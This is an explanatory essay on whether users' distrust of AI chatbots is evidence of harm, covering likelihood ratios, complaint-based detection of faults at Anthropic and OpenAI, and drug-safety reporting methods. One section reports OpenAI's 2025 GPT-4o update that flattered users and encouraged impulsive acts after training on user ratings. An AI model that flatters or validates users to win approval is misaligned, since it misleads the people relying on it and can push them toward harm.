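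### Odds, likelihood ratios and a ceiling

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives the rule in its simplest form, in which one multiplies the earlier odds by a likelihood ratio to get the new odds:

odds of harm after hearing of the distrust = odds before × *P*(distrust | harmful) ÷ *P*(distrust | harmless)

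The last part is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of distrust if the chatbot is harmful divided by the probability of distrust if it is harmless. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of harm, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. The stranger's distrust is therefore evidence of harm only if a user would be less likely to distrust a harmless chatbot than a harmful one.

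In the calculations that follow, a chatbot is harmful if it leaves a substantial share of the people who use it for some purpose worse off. Harming at least one person would be too weak a test, because a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has almost certainly done that, and we don't need a stranger's opinion to establish it. The 10% starting chance that a chatbot is harmful is only an illustration.

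Suppose that 60% of people would distrust even a harmless chatbot. At most, 100% would distrust a harmful one, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67. If we start with a 10% suspicion of harm, or odds of 1 to 9, the stranger's bare "no" can raise that to at most about 16%, however strongly she feels.

Even 16% is too high, because it assumes that every user of a harmful chatbot would distrust it. If that were true, one user who trusted a chatbot would prove it harmless. If 70% of people would distrust a harmful chatbot and 60% would distrust a harmless one, the ratio is 1.17, and the probability of harm rises from 10% to 11.5%.

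Nobody knows what share of users would distrust a harmless chatbot, because nobody has polled the users of one known to be harmless. The 60% is close to the 59% of Americans who told Pew they had little or no confidence in AI companies, but that question was about companies, not chatbots. In the Reuters Institute's six-country survey, only 17% of people said they distrusted ChatGPT. If 17% were the figure for a harmless chatbot, the ratio could be at most 5.9, and distrust could in principle raise the probability of harm from 10% to 40%. Distrust of a named product could therefore be stronger evidence than a "no" to "Do you trust AI?", though it won't necessarily be.

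### An estimate from experiments

A ceiling is only the largest value the ratio could have. Estimating its actual size requires knowing how often people distrust a bad system and how often they distrust a good one. The experiments by Jones and colleagues come close to measuring these rates, if rejecting an assistant's advice is taken as a proxy for distrust and an assistant that had always been wrong as a proxy for a harmful system. The table uses the conversations in Experiment 3.

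| | Rejected the always-wrong assistant | Rejected the always-right assistant | Likelihood ratio | A 10% chance of harm becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 79% | 33% | 2.4 | 21% |
| Without feedback | 52% | 62% | 0.8 | 8.5% |

The difference between 52% and 62% was not statistically significant, so rejection without feedback is best read as no evidence, and the 10% stays at 10%. Taken literally, the second row would make distrust a mild sign of a good system. Assuming groups of about equal size, a rough 95% range for the ratio is 0.6 to 1.2 without feedback and 1.6 to 3.6 with it.

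The other experiments show a similar contrast, though the numbers differ. In Experiment 1, where students got feedback and were unsure of their own answers, 39% rejected the always-wrong assistant and 5% rejected the always-right one, a ratio of almost 8. That 5% was only two people, and one more would have cut the ratio to about 5. In Experiment 2, without feedback, the ratio was 1.1.

A generic user could belong in either row, since we don't know whether she ever found out which answers were right. If one user in five gets clear feedback, and the rest reject good and bad assistants alike 57% of the time, then 61% of all users would reject the bad assistant and 52% the good one. The ratio is about 1.2, so a generic user's distrust would raise a 10% chance of harm to a little under 12%. If half of all users got clear feedback, it would raise it to about 14%.

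### What the stand-ins leave out

The students' attitudes seem to have reflected the assistant's accuracy somewhat better than their behaviour did. Even without feedback, those in Experiment 3 rated the always-wrong assistant as significantly more deceptive than the always-right one. A questionnaire might therefore provide some evidence that isn't in the table, and the true ratio without feedback could be a little above 1.

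In the last conversation, even the assistant that had always been right argued for a wrong answer. A student who rejected that answer was right to do so, perhaps without distrusting the assistant at all, so the 33% in the table includes people who simply knew the answer.

An always-wrong assistant is also a poor model of a harmful chatbot. None of the students lost anything by believing it, and real systems differ far less from one another. Suppose one chatbot is right 90% of the time and another 95%, and a user checks 20 answers from each and starts to distrust a chatbot at its first mistake. She would have an 88% chance of distrusting the worse one and a 64% chance of distrusting the better one. The ratio is only 1.4, even though she checks every answer and distrusts a chatbot only after it makes a mistake. Most users check less, which suggests that 2.4 is too high for ordinary chatbots.

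### Harmed users who still trust the chatbot

A chatbot's wrong answer usually harms the person who asked only if they believe it. Users who distrust the chatbot check more of its answers or ignore them, so the people it harms will often be those who trusted it. Whether they keep trusting it depends on whether they discover that the answer was wrong.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users of one chatbot, 600 distrust it and 400 trust it. Wrong answers harm 6 of the distrustful users (1%) and 20 of the trusting ones (5%). The table shows how well distrust identifies the harmed users.

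| Trusting users who discover the harm and lose trust | Distrust among the 26 harmed | Distrust among the 974 unharmed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the 20 | 23% | 61% | 0.4 |
| Half | 62% | 61% | 1.0 |
| All | 100% | 61% | 1.6 |

If nobody finds out about the harm, a distrustful user is less likely than average to have been harmed. Distrust could still be weak evidence that the chatbot harms people in general, but a search for victims could find proportionally fewer among distrustful users than among other users.

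In a survey for the Canadian Medical Association, 27% of respondents trusted AI for health information, and those who had followed its advice were five times as likely to report harm, according to Global News' *Using AI for medical advice can cause you harm, Canadian doctors warn*. Part of that gap may arise because sick people ask for more advice and have more go wrong. The survey still suggests that people who acted on AI's answers are the ones to ask about harm, whatever they now think of AI.

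The same survey shows that false claims from one source can make people distrust another. Ritchie (2026) reported for the Canadian Press that half of respondents said misinformation had made them sceptical of advice from their health care providers, and 69% said it had made them doubt other health information online. If a false claim on a website makes a patient doubt her doctor, her doubt is at most evidence about the website. Similarly, a user may distrust a chatbot because of what another company's product did.

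### A thousand opinions from the same news

One stranger's distrust is weak evidence of harm, but the distrust of a thousand strangers would be overwhelming evidence if they had formed their opinions separately. If each distrustful opinion had a likelihood ratio of 1.1, ten independent ones would multiply the odds of harm by about 2.6, raising a 10% chance to 22%. A thousand would multiply the odds by a number with more than 40 digits.

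People who read the same news don't form their opinions separately. Statisticians have a formula for a similar problem in survey research, where people from one village tend to give similar answers. If *n* people's opinions have a correlation of ρ (rho) with each other, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

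With a ρ of 0.1, 1,000 people count as about 10 independent people. Asking more people hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, so a million people would also count as about 10. With a ρ of 0.01, the 1,000 would count as about 91. The formula describes how precisely a sample measures an average, so it is only a rough guide to multiplying likelihood ratios. The calculation should also include users who trust the chatbot, as evidence against harm.

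Users can agree without having copied one another. If a thousand users have each caught a chatbot in a mistake, their opinions match because the chatbot keeps making mistakes, which is what their opinions should reflect. The ρ in the formula should include only the similarity in opinion that would remain among users of equally good or equally bad systems, for instance because they had all read the same alarming article. A poll can't show how much of the agreement is of this kind.

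*AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) surveyed 100 people, of whom 89% agreed that AI algorithms can be biased and only one disagreed, but far from all of them had encountered such bias themselves. Algorithms can indeed be biased, but most respondents probably learned this from teachers, articles and each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 89 independent observations would be.

### Reasons and first-hand reports

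The pollster could learn much more by asking the stranger why. Suppose she replies that the chatbot gave her the wrong tax deadline and she paid a late fee. Few users of any chatbot would say this, but the share who would should depend heavily on how good the chatbot is. If 2% of a harmful chatbot's users would report such a loss and 0.1% of a harmless one's would, perhaps because they misread the answer, the likelihood ratio is 20, which raises a 10% chance of harm to 69%.

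These percentages are invented, but in general a specific report can be stronger evidence of harm than a bare attitude because users of a harmless chatbot are less likely to make it. The ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the probability that such a user would say the same thing. That probability may be 60% for distrust, which limits the ratio to 1.67, but it is 0.1% for the late fee, which limits the ratio to 1,000.

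A reason can also make distrust less informative. If the stranger dislikes the company's owner or worries about her job, the ratio drops to about 1, since she would say the same of an excellent chatbot. The ratio for bare distrust is the average of the ratios for all the reasons behind it, weighted by how common each reason is among users of a harmless chatbot. A few accounts of real losses barely change that average if most people have other reasons.

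Some people distrust AI without having a particular incident in mind. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) studied how LGBTQ+ people use chatbots for health and relationship advice. Of the 13 participants with negative views of AI, six didn't connect their scepticism with any tool or experience. One participant in the study had never used a chatbot but expected to feel very negative about it. Others had a specific worry, most often that relying on AI for answers would dull people's thinking. Someone could investigate that worry, but not a general dislike.

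Doubts about a particular answer can be informative even when the user never learns the truth. In the early conversations of Experiment 3, when the assistant disagreed with students who got no feedback, they rejected 52% of its false claims and 19% of its true ones, or false claims 2.7 times as often. These students felt sure of their own answers, so they had something to compare the claims with. When they saw a one-line hint instead of a conversation, they rejected false claims only 0.9 times as often as true ones, which suggests that in the conversations they were responding to weak arguments. A user who says "that can't be right about my tax form" may therefore be worth listening to, even if her general opinion of chatbots isn't much evidence.

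### Distrust as a mistake

Researchers who study trust calibration would say that distrust of a reliable system is an error. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) defines undertrust as the rejection of a system that is "in fact, safe and reliable". Research on trust calibration goes back to studies of automation in the 1980s, according to *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026).

The case for treating a user's distrust as weak evidence of harm is strongest where a mistake can do serious harm. An operator who switches off a working alarm because he doesn't believe it makes the plant more dangerous, however sincere he is. Anyone who takes his distrust as a sign that something is wrong with the alarm repeats his mistake. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* adds that people may reject even a perfectly safe system if nobody understands it. We should therefore expect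 a good deal of distrust of harmless systems, which keeps the likelihood ratio low.

Distrust can still be useful evidence on this view. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers in this tradition consider trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. If untrustworthiness caused people's distrust in the same way, distrust would be excellent evidence. Its likelihood ratio would be high, which is more or less what it means for a group of users to be well calibrated.

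Researchers can measure this for single answers. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, describes assessing whether reliance is appropriate by both how often people accept correct output and how often they reject incorrect output. The likelihood ratio of a rejection is the share of incorrect output that people reject divided by the share of correct output they reject. In the experiment from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where the AI was right on 75% of trials, participants rejected 39% of the incorrect advice and 28% of the correct advice. The ratio was 1.4, so a rejection raised the chance that the advice was wrong from 25% to 32%.

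The calibration view is weak here because we can call the stranger's distrust an error only after establishing that the chatbot is safe and reliable. A company that dismissed her distrust as poor calibration without testing its system would be assuming the answer to the question she raised.

### Healthy distrust

Paaßen and colleagues object that distrust can be right even when a system passes its tests. In their example, a customer might justifiably distrust the certified program that her health insurer uses to set her premium. The insurer earns more if the program overestimates her risk, she can't see how it reaches its scores, and perhaps a machine should never make such a decision.

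Calibration research can help a doctor decide when to accept a program's output and when to override it, but it has little to offer this customer, because nobody asks her to do either. Paaßen and colleagues borrow a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann between risks, which people take by their own decisions, and dangers, which come from outside. The insurer takes a risk when it adopts the program, while the customer faces a danger, much like people who live near a nuclear plant and had no say in building it. Greater accuracy might not help her either, since a correct prediction of illness could cost her more than a wrong prediction of health.

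They count distrust as healthy only if it rests on something else the person trusts, such as a doctor's experience with the diagnosis in question, a computer scientist's knowledge of how image programs fail, or press reports of discrimination. But they also allow for mere unease and intuition, and admit that this strengthens the objection that people would use good systems too little. They reply that the record of discrimination, surveillance and data theft justifies some delay while people work out whether they want AI in a given role. That is a good answer for an insurer or a welfare office planning a new system, but it is less convincing for a patient who has to decide tonight whether to take two pills together.

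Healthy distrust is also weaker evidence of harm than one might expect. Paaßen and colleagues write that the insurer's incentive to overcharge justifies the customer's distrust, even if the insurer doesn't overcharge anyone. So a person can be right to distrust a system that has done her no harm. Any evidence of harm comes from the conflict of interest. Once an investigator knows that the insurer profits from high scores, learning that a customer distrusts the program for that reason adds almost nothing. Her distrust is more useful to someone who didn't know about the conflict, because asking her about her distrust could reveal it.

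### Distrust among marginalised groups

For some groups, distrust may reflect a history of injury. Knowles, Fledderjohann and colleagues (2023) argue in *Trustworthy AI and the Logics of Intersectional Resistance* that people who have experienced "institutional callousness" have sufficient cause to distrust AI, even if no AI system has ever wronged them. One of their examples is SyRI, a program that Dutch authorities aimed at deprived neighbourhoods, searching many government databases for people who might be committing benefits fraud. A resident whom SyRI never flagged could still reasonably expect the next program to harm her, because she is predicting how an institution will use a new tool from how it has treated people like her. She may know that record better than the tool's developers do.

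Knowles and colleagues also point out that people with money and security can more easily bear the consequences of misplaced trust. Suppose that trusting a system brings a gain if it works and a loss if it fails. Trust is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below gain ÷ (gain + loss). If the gain and loss are equal, a person should trust the system whenever the chance of failure is below 50%. If her loss would be 19 times her gain, perhaps because she would lose her home, she should refuse once the chance of failure passes 5%.

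This is a strong defence of her distrust, but her refusal doesn't show that failure is likely, because refusing is rational at a 6% chance of failure. A wealthy user who refused the same system with as much to gain as to lose would imply a much worse opinion of it.

Some of this distrust appears to come from direct experience. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively* (2025) notes that facial recognition systems often misclassify transgender and nonbinary people. Oliver Haimson, who led the research, said that wary people have often dealt with systems that misidentified, excluded or harmed them because of their gender or disability. *I had nobody to turn to* found a similar difference in attitudes toward chatbots. Only 33% of transgender respondents felt positive about them overall, compared with 73% of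 other LGBTQ+ respondents and 83% of non-LGBTQ+ respondents.

A transgender man whom a face scanner has repeatedly misidentified has excellent evidence about face scanners. His distrust of a chatbot that drafts letters may come from the same experience, in which case it is weak evidence about the chatbot. *Humble Machines* (Knowles, D’Cruz and colleagues, 2022) suggests another reason people distrust AI, which is that they see it as distrusting them. It refers to systems that judge whether someone is creditworthy, honest or fit for bail. The poster doesn't test this idea, but the idea would explain why people may be warier of AI that makes decisions about them than of AI that answers their questions.

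Studies differ on whether marginalised groups distrust AI more. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which Black respondents were less likely to choose an AI system over a human provider. But in the survey for *From tools to thieves* (2025), Black participants reported more trust in AI than white participants and were more willing to adopt it. The questions differed, and the samples may have too. But if groups with similar histories of mistreatment can report either more trust or less, an observer can't use a group's level of trust to infer how much it has been harmed.

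When a system harms one group in particular, averaging over all users can hide the evidence. Suppose a group makes up 5% of users, and 40% of its members would distrust a harmless chatbot, while 80% would distrust one that harmed them. Everyone else's distrust is 60% in both cases. Harm to the group then raises overall distrust only from 59% to 61%, a likelihood ratio of 1.03. Within the group, the ratio is 2. A developer who knew which group a distrustful user belonged to could therefore learn more from that distrust than one who knew nothing about the user.

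### The danger of discounting speakers

Calling someone's distrust weak evidence can sound like saying that she doesn't matter. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases in which a hearer believes a speaker less because of prejudice about who the speaker is. In her best-known example, from the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, an all-white jury in Alabama disbelieves Tom Robinson, a Black man who is telling the truth. The jury convicts him of a crime he didn't commit, and it also wrongs him as someone who can know things and tell others.

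Applied to AI, Fricker's warning is that experts may call a complaint uninformed because of who makes it. They could even use a likelihood ratio to make this prejudice look scientific. A developer who has never had trouble with face scanners might guess that people often complain about scanners that work well, set the ratio near 1, and never look into the complaints.

Assigning a low ratio to a bare attitude involves no judgement of the speaker. The pollster can fully believe the stranger when she says she distrusts the chatbot, and still doubt the inference from her attitude to the chatbot's effects. That inference would be just as doubtful if she were a judge or the head of a bank. Tom Robinson's case was different because he gave a first-hand account of what had happened and the jurors refused to believe it. Someone who discounted the stranger's account of her late fee because of her accent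 or her job would be treating her as the jurors treated him.

This reply is sound for a generic user, because the pollster knows nothing about that user that could cause prejudice. It doesn't settle every case, because a rule that treats all speakers alike can still favour those who find it easier to give reasons. If an automated system refuses a man a loan, he may have no way to learn why, and can report only a sense that something is wrong. His suspicion is still weak evidence. But the lender is partly responsible for its vagueness, and would be wrong to count his lack of detail in its own favour. The fair course is to ask him what happened and look up his file.

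### When users don't distrust the system

If a user's distrust is evidence that a chatbot is harmful, the absence of distrust must be evidence that it is safe. If 70% of users would distrust a harmful chatbot and 60% would distrust a harmless one, finding that a user doesn't distrust the chatbot has a likelihood ratio of 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. That lowers a 10% chance of harm to about 8%.

Trust can be better evidence than this if the user has seen how the answers turned out. In Experiment 3, 21% of students with feedback followed the always-wrong assistant and 67% followed the always-right one. With that ratio of 0.31, a student's willingness to follow an assistant would lower a 10% chance of harm to about 3%. Without feedback, the ratio was 1.3, again not significantly different from 1. Satisfaction from a user who has never checked an answer is therefore very weak evidence about harm, roughly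 as weak as suspicion from such a user.

A user's trust is especially weak evidence about rare disasters. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that repeated satisfactory use can raise people's reliance on a system faster than its quality justifies, while severe failures may be too rare to correct that reliance. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 times. A person who asks it 1,000 questions in a year has about a 90% chance of never getting one, and will probably end the year content. Yet a million such users would receive about 100,000 dangerous answers. One user is about 0.9 times as likely to end the year content with this chatbot as with one that never gives a dangerous answer, so her trust barely changes the odds that the chatbot is dangerous.

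Some failures also leave nothing for the user to notice. *Caveat Usor* recommends being ready to drop trust at signs of malfunction, which doesn't include actively searching for those signs. That seems a reasonable way to use a machine, and if such users keep trusting it, that is some evidence that it isn't failing in obvious ways. Their trust is no evidence about a made-up tax rule that nobody questions, or about an insurer's risk program. A customer who has never heard of the program doesn't distrust it, but she may be paying a higher premium because of it.

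## When many users complain: reports as a warning signal

Suppose the retired teacher notices that her chatbot has started to garble recipes, and she writes to the company that makes it. Her complaint alone is weak evidence of a fault, because some users complain every day even when a chatbot works as well as ever. The company can learn more from all the complaints together. It can compare their number with the usual number, look for clusters around a particular version, time or task, and then test the suspected cause directly.

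An example with invented numbers shows how a real fault can go unnoticed. A chatbot answers a million questions a day, and users complain about one answer in 10,000, or 100 a day. Chance alone typically moves the daily number of complaints up or down by about 10. A fault then spoils some of the answers, and users complain about one in 1,000 of the spoiled answers.

| Share of answers with the fault | Complaints about faulty answers | Complaints about other answers | Total |
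|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.8% | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| 16% | 160 | 84 | 244 |

A day with 244 complaints is far outside the normal range, but a day with 107 looks normal. The company could still detect the smaller fault if it knew which servers had produced the answers. If all the faulty answers came from one group of servers, complaints about that group would rise from the usual 0.8 a day to about eight. Without a fault, a group of that size would get that many complaints on only about two days in a million.

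A company that sorts its complaints by thousands of combinations of version, hour, country and task will find some clusters that are due to chance, so it still has to test the suspected cause of any cluster.

### Three faults at Anthropic

The shares in the table come from a real case at Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025), an error on 5 August 2025 began sending about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers meant for much longer inputs. Some users complained that month that Claude's answers had got worse, but Anthropic had trouble telling the early reports from the normal variation in feedback.

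On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more of them to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped that day, though the company didn't immediately connect the two. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the misrouting affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

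Two more faults had begun by then, on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or errors into code. The other sometimes made Claude discard the most probable next word. Because the three faults caused different symptoms at different rates, the complaints seemed to contradict each other.

Some users were also affected much more than others. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server, and their follow-up messages tended to go there too. Customers who used Claude through Amazon's cloud service were almost unaffected, with at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong server. Two programmers who disagreed about whether Claude had got worse could therefore both have been describing their own experience accurately.

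Anthropic's standard tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most conversations that users hadn't reported. The company traced the strange characters to a wrong setting and reversed it on 2 September. It corrected the routing error on 4 September, but the fix didn't reach every platform until 18 September. The word-dropping fault was harder to diagnose because the same question could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in one model, Haiku 3.5. It never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4, but undid the change there as a precaution.

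In *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the faults. All these figures come from Anthropic. A company has little reason to invent embarrassing faults, so its account is better evidence that these three existed than that there were no others.

### Good ratings for a bad update

OpenAI had the opposite problem in April 2025, when users' ratings made a bad update look like an improvement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that led GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes weakened the existing signal that had limited sycophancy.

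Before the launch, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy. It also did well in an A/B test, which compared the ratings and behaviour of a small group of users who got the new version with those of everyone else. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend hours talking to each new model, said the update's behaviour felt slightly off. The company gave more weight to the good test results and launched the update.

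OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, usage data and users' feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but OpenAI did not say in either statement how many users received the update or how many complained about it.

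Average ratings are a poor way to find this kind of fault, because flattery raises ratings. If an update pleases 50 more users in every 1,000 and encourages one of them to do something reckless, the average still rises. Complaints can be more useful because they come from the few people who noticed something wrong. Many users also posted screenshots of the flattery, so OpenAI's staff could see the behaviour without relying on anyone's general impression.

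This case alone doesn't show that OpenAI should always heed its testers' unease, because we don't know how often they feel the same about good updates. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on such signals even when A/B tests look good. That seems sensible even if the testers are often wrong, because a false alarm only delays an update, while this bad update reached the public in two days.

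### Complaints in 2026

Claude Code's users had reason to complain again in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes.

| Change | Began | Ended | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude reasoned less by default, to save time | 4 March | 7 April | Users found it less intelligent |
| A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions left idle for over an hour | 26 March | 10 April | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
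| An instruction told Claude to write less | 16 April | 20 April | A 3% drop on one test |

Anthropic didn't say what share of traffic each change affected. The early complaints again looked like normal variation, and neither Anthropic's tests nor its employees' use of the tool reproduced the problems at first. Many employees were using a different version from the public one, and an unrelated change in how the tool displayed Claude's reasoning concealed the bug in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of testing, and the 3% drop appeared only when engineers removed lines from Claude's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests.

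Users were right that Claude Code had got worse. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported on 16 April that much of the speculation about the cause was about deliberate cuts, either to save money or to free computing power for a newer model called Mythos. Anthropic denied this. It had undone two of the three changes before 16 April, and it introduced the third that day.

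The theory had some basis, since Anthropic had deliberately made Claude think less and write less, and had told users in the product about the reduced thinking. But complaints were much better evidence of the symptoms than of the company's motives, because a programmer can see that Claude has forgotten what it was doing but not why. Some users also resented how long the company took to agree with them, and Fortune (2026) reported that they felt "gaslit".

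A complaint is easier to confirm if it includes something engineers can check. In August 2026, ChatGPT subscribers suspected that they weren't always getting the model they had selected. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one of them pointed to a label in the data behind the answers. The label showed a smaller model, GPT-5.5-mini, while the screen still showed the larger one. Another post there, *August 26 Update*, reports that OpenAI then acknowledged and fixed an error that had sent about 3% of requests in its Pro and Thinking modes to the smaller model.

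That post is a second-hand source for the 3%. Its writer also listed about 20 other problems, including files that ChatGPT wrongly called missing and a sidebar that wouldn't open, and warned that they might not share a cause. The routing error makes the writer more credible, but OpenAI would still have to investigate the sidebar separately. Some switches may also have been deliberate, since OpenAI may limit access to some models based on account activity, according to an apparent staff reply in the earlier thread.

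### When tests find no large fault

In the autumn of 2025, a growing number of users complained that Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, had become worse since around 15 September, when a new model launched. OpenAI saw no sign of this in its own use of the tool or in its main statistics, but it still assigned a team to spend a week thinking of possible causes and testing them one by one. Employees switched to the same setup as customers, engineers linked users' reports to the exact hardware that had produced each answer, and the team retested many past versions of the program.

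Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, wrote that the team had found no "conclusive large issue" that would explain a steady decline, but had found smaller ones. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. A bug that made Codex switch languages in the middle of an answer affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

When a conversation is about to exceed what the model can take in, Codex summarises it and continues from the summary. The most interesting finding was that Codex's performance dropped with each summary, and a growing share of sessions included them. People were also connecting Codex to more outside tools, which OpenAI advises against. A user's results could therefore have kept getting worse even though the model hadn't changed.

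The search was thorough enough to make a large hidden fault unlikely, but one was still possible because Anthropic's tests had missed real faults before. Some users had hit a small bug, and others had probably noticed the effects of their own longer sessions, so it would be unfair to say that they had imagined the problem.

For Google's Gemini, the only evidence is a poll of a technology website's readers. *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026) reports that in more than 60% of over 1,200 votes, readers said Gemini had got worse in recent months, and in just under 20% they said it hadn't. Readers chose whether to take part, and annoyed users had more reason to do so. The site had also previously discussed whether Gemini was getting "dumber".

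People may also report a decline when a chatbot has stayed the same. Axios mentions habituation, where users get used to what once impressed them and start to notice the flaws. The poll would be more informative if the site had asked the same question about ChatGPT and Claude. If 60% of their users also saw a decline, the result would reveal little about Gemini in particular. It would be even better to test Gemini directly. Anyone who had saved its answers to 100 questions in the spring could ask the same questions again and have people compare the two sets of answers without knowing which was which.

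### How drug regulators use reports

Drug regulators have faced the same difficulty since the 1960s, when several countries began collecting reports of suspected side effects after thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects. Doctors and patients send in reports, but regulators often don't know how many people took each drug. They can still compare the reports through disproportionality analysis, in which statisticians check whether a side effect makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about all other drugs.

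Here is an invented example.

| | Reports of liver injury | Reports of anything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New drug** | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| **All other drugs** | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Liver injury accounts for 4% of the reports about the new drug (20 ÷ 500) and 1% of the reports about other drugs (1,000 ÷ 100,000). Dividing the first share by the second gives a proportional reporting ratio of 4. In 2001, Evans, Waller and Davis proposed treating a combination of drug and side effect as a signal if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a statistical test indicates that chance is an unlikely explanation.

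A test of this method on British reports about 15 new drugs produced 481 signals. About 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the patients' illnesses, and 17% needed further study. So the method finds real side effects, but a signal doesn't prove that the drug caused the problem. For example, if doctors prescribed a new drug mainly to heavy drinkers, those patients would have more liver failure than other people even without the drug.

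A ratio of 4 doesn't show how common liver injury is either, because the 20 reports could come from 2,000 patients or from two million. Most cases never reach the regulator. In a 2006 review of 37 studies of underreporting, Hazell and Shakir found that about 94% of side effects went unreported in the typical study.

The ratio can change even when the drug's effects haven't. If a newspaper story prompts 20 more people to report liver injuries they wouldn't otherwise have reported, the ratio rises from 4 to 7.7. If instead the drug also causes headaches and 1,500 people report them, liver injury drops to 1% of the drug's reports (20 ÷ 2,000), so the ratio falls to 1 and the signal disappears.

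An AI developer could use the same method to check whether wrong medical advice makes up an unusually large share of the complaints about a new model. The method would have the same weaknesses here. For example, if the model were also slow, thousands of complaints about speed could make the share about medical advice look normal.

But the developer has two advantages over the regulator. The developer knows how many answers each model has given, so it can calculate complaints per million answers. It can also give the question that led to a complaint to both the old and new models many times and compare the results, whereas a regulator can't rerun a patient's reaction to a drug.

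### Public databases and flaw reports

People outside the companies have neither advantage. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, is a public archive whose editors take most of their cases from news stories. The OECD runs a monitor that uses software to search the news for incidents. Both help people learn what kinds of things go wrong. An engineer designing a chatbot for teenagers, for example, can read about what happened with earlier ones.

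The archives are much less useful for measuring how often things go wrong. Journalists prefer shocking cases, so a death linked to ChatGPT is more likely to enter an archive than 10,000 late tax payments. Like Charlotin's database of invented court cases, the archives also don't record how many times people used the systems. If recorded incidents double in a year while use triples, each use has become a third less likely to produce a recorded incident, but a chart of incidents would seem to show AI getting more dangerous.

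A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the state to set up an official channel where members of the public, as well as developers, can report "critical safety incidents" involving the most advanced models. The term covers only extreme events, such as a death caused by the loss of control over a model. The teacher couldn't use this channel to report a wrong tax deadline, or even a wrong drug dose.

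In 2025, Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues proposed a broader system, modelled on how security researchers report software vulnerabilities. Anyone who found a flaw in an AI system would fill in a standard form identifying it and explaining how to reproduce the problem. Developers would promise not to sue people who looked for flaws in good faith. A central body would pass each report to every company whose models might share the flaw, because a trick that defeats one chatbot's safeguards often works on others.

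Such reports would be far more useful than a poll about whether a chatbot feels worse, because engineers could repeat the test. But they would also be biased, since the people most likely to file them are skilled users who look for flaws. A researcher might ask odd questions for an hour before getting a dangerous answer that no ordinary user would see. Her report would show that the flaw exists, but the developer would have to search its records to find out whether anyone had run into it by accident.

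No reporting system can find harm that nobody notices. In a 2011 study of 795 patients' records at three American hospitals, David Classen and colleagues used several methods to find 393 cases in which medical care had injured someone. The hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had picked up four of them. Reviewers found most of the rest by reading the records for signs of injury, whether or not anyone had complained. An AI developer could likewise have experts check a random sample of its chatbot's answers about medicines, including those that users had rated highly.

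## How AI models respond to a user who distrusts them

Users who doubt a chatbot often tell the chatbot itself rather than the company that made it. If the retired teacher's chatbot gives her a tax deadline, she might ask, "Are you sure?" Another day, she might start by saying that she doesn't trust AI or the companies that sell it. She would say this whatever date the chatbot gave, whereas "Are you sure?" questions one particular answer.

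If a user who distrusts AI asks a chatbot for a tax deadline and then asks "Are you sure?", a good chatbot would check the date again and change it only if it found a mistake. To address her general distrust, it would link to the tax office's page and mention that the rules may have changed since its training. It would rarely have a reason to give her a different date, because the deadline doesn't depend on what she thinks of AI.

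A user's distrust sometimes affects what the best answer is. If a user who distrusts the company behind a chatbot asks whether to pay for the premium version, the company does have a conflict of interest, and a good answer would say so and suggest independent reviews. If she says she would rather not use AI for her taxes at all, the most useful answer may be the tax office's phone number.

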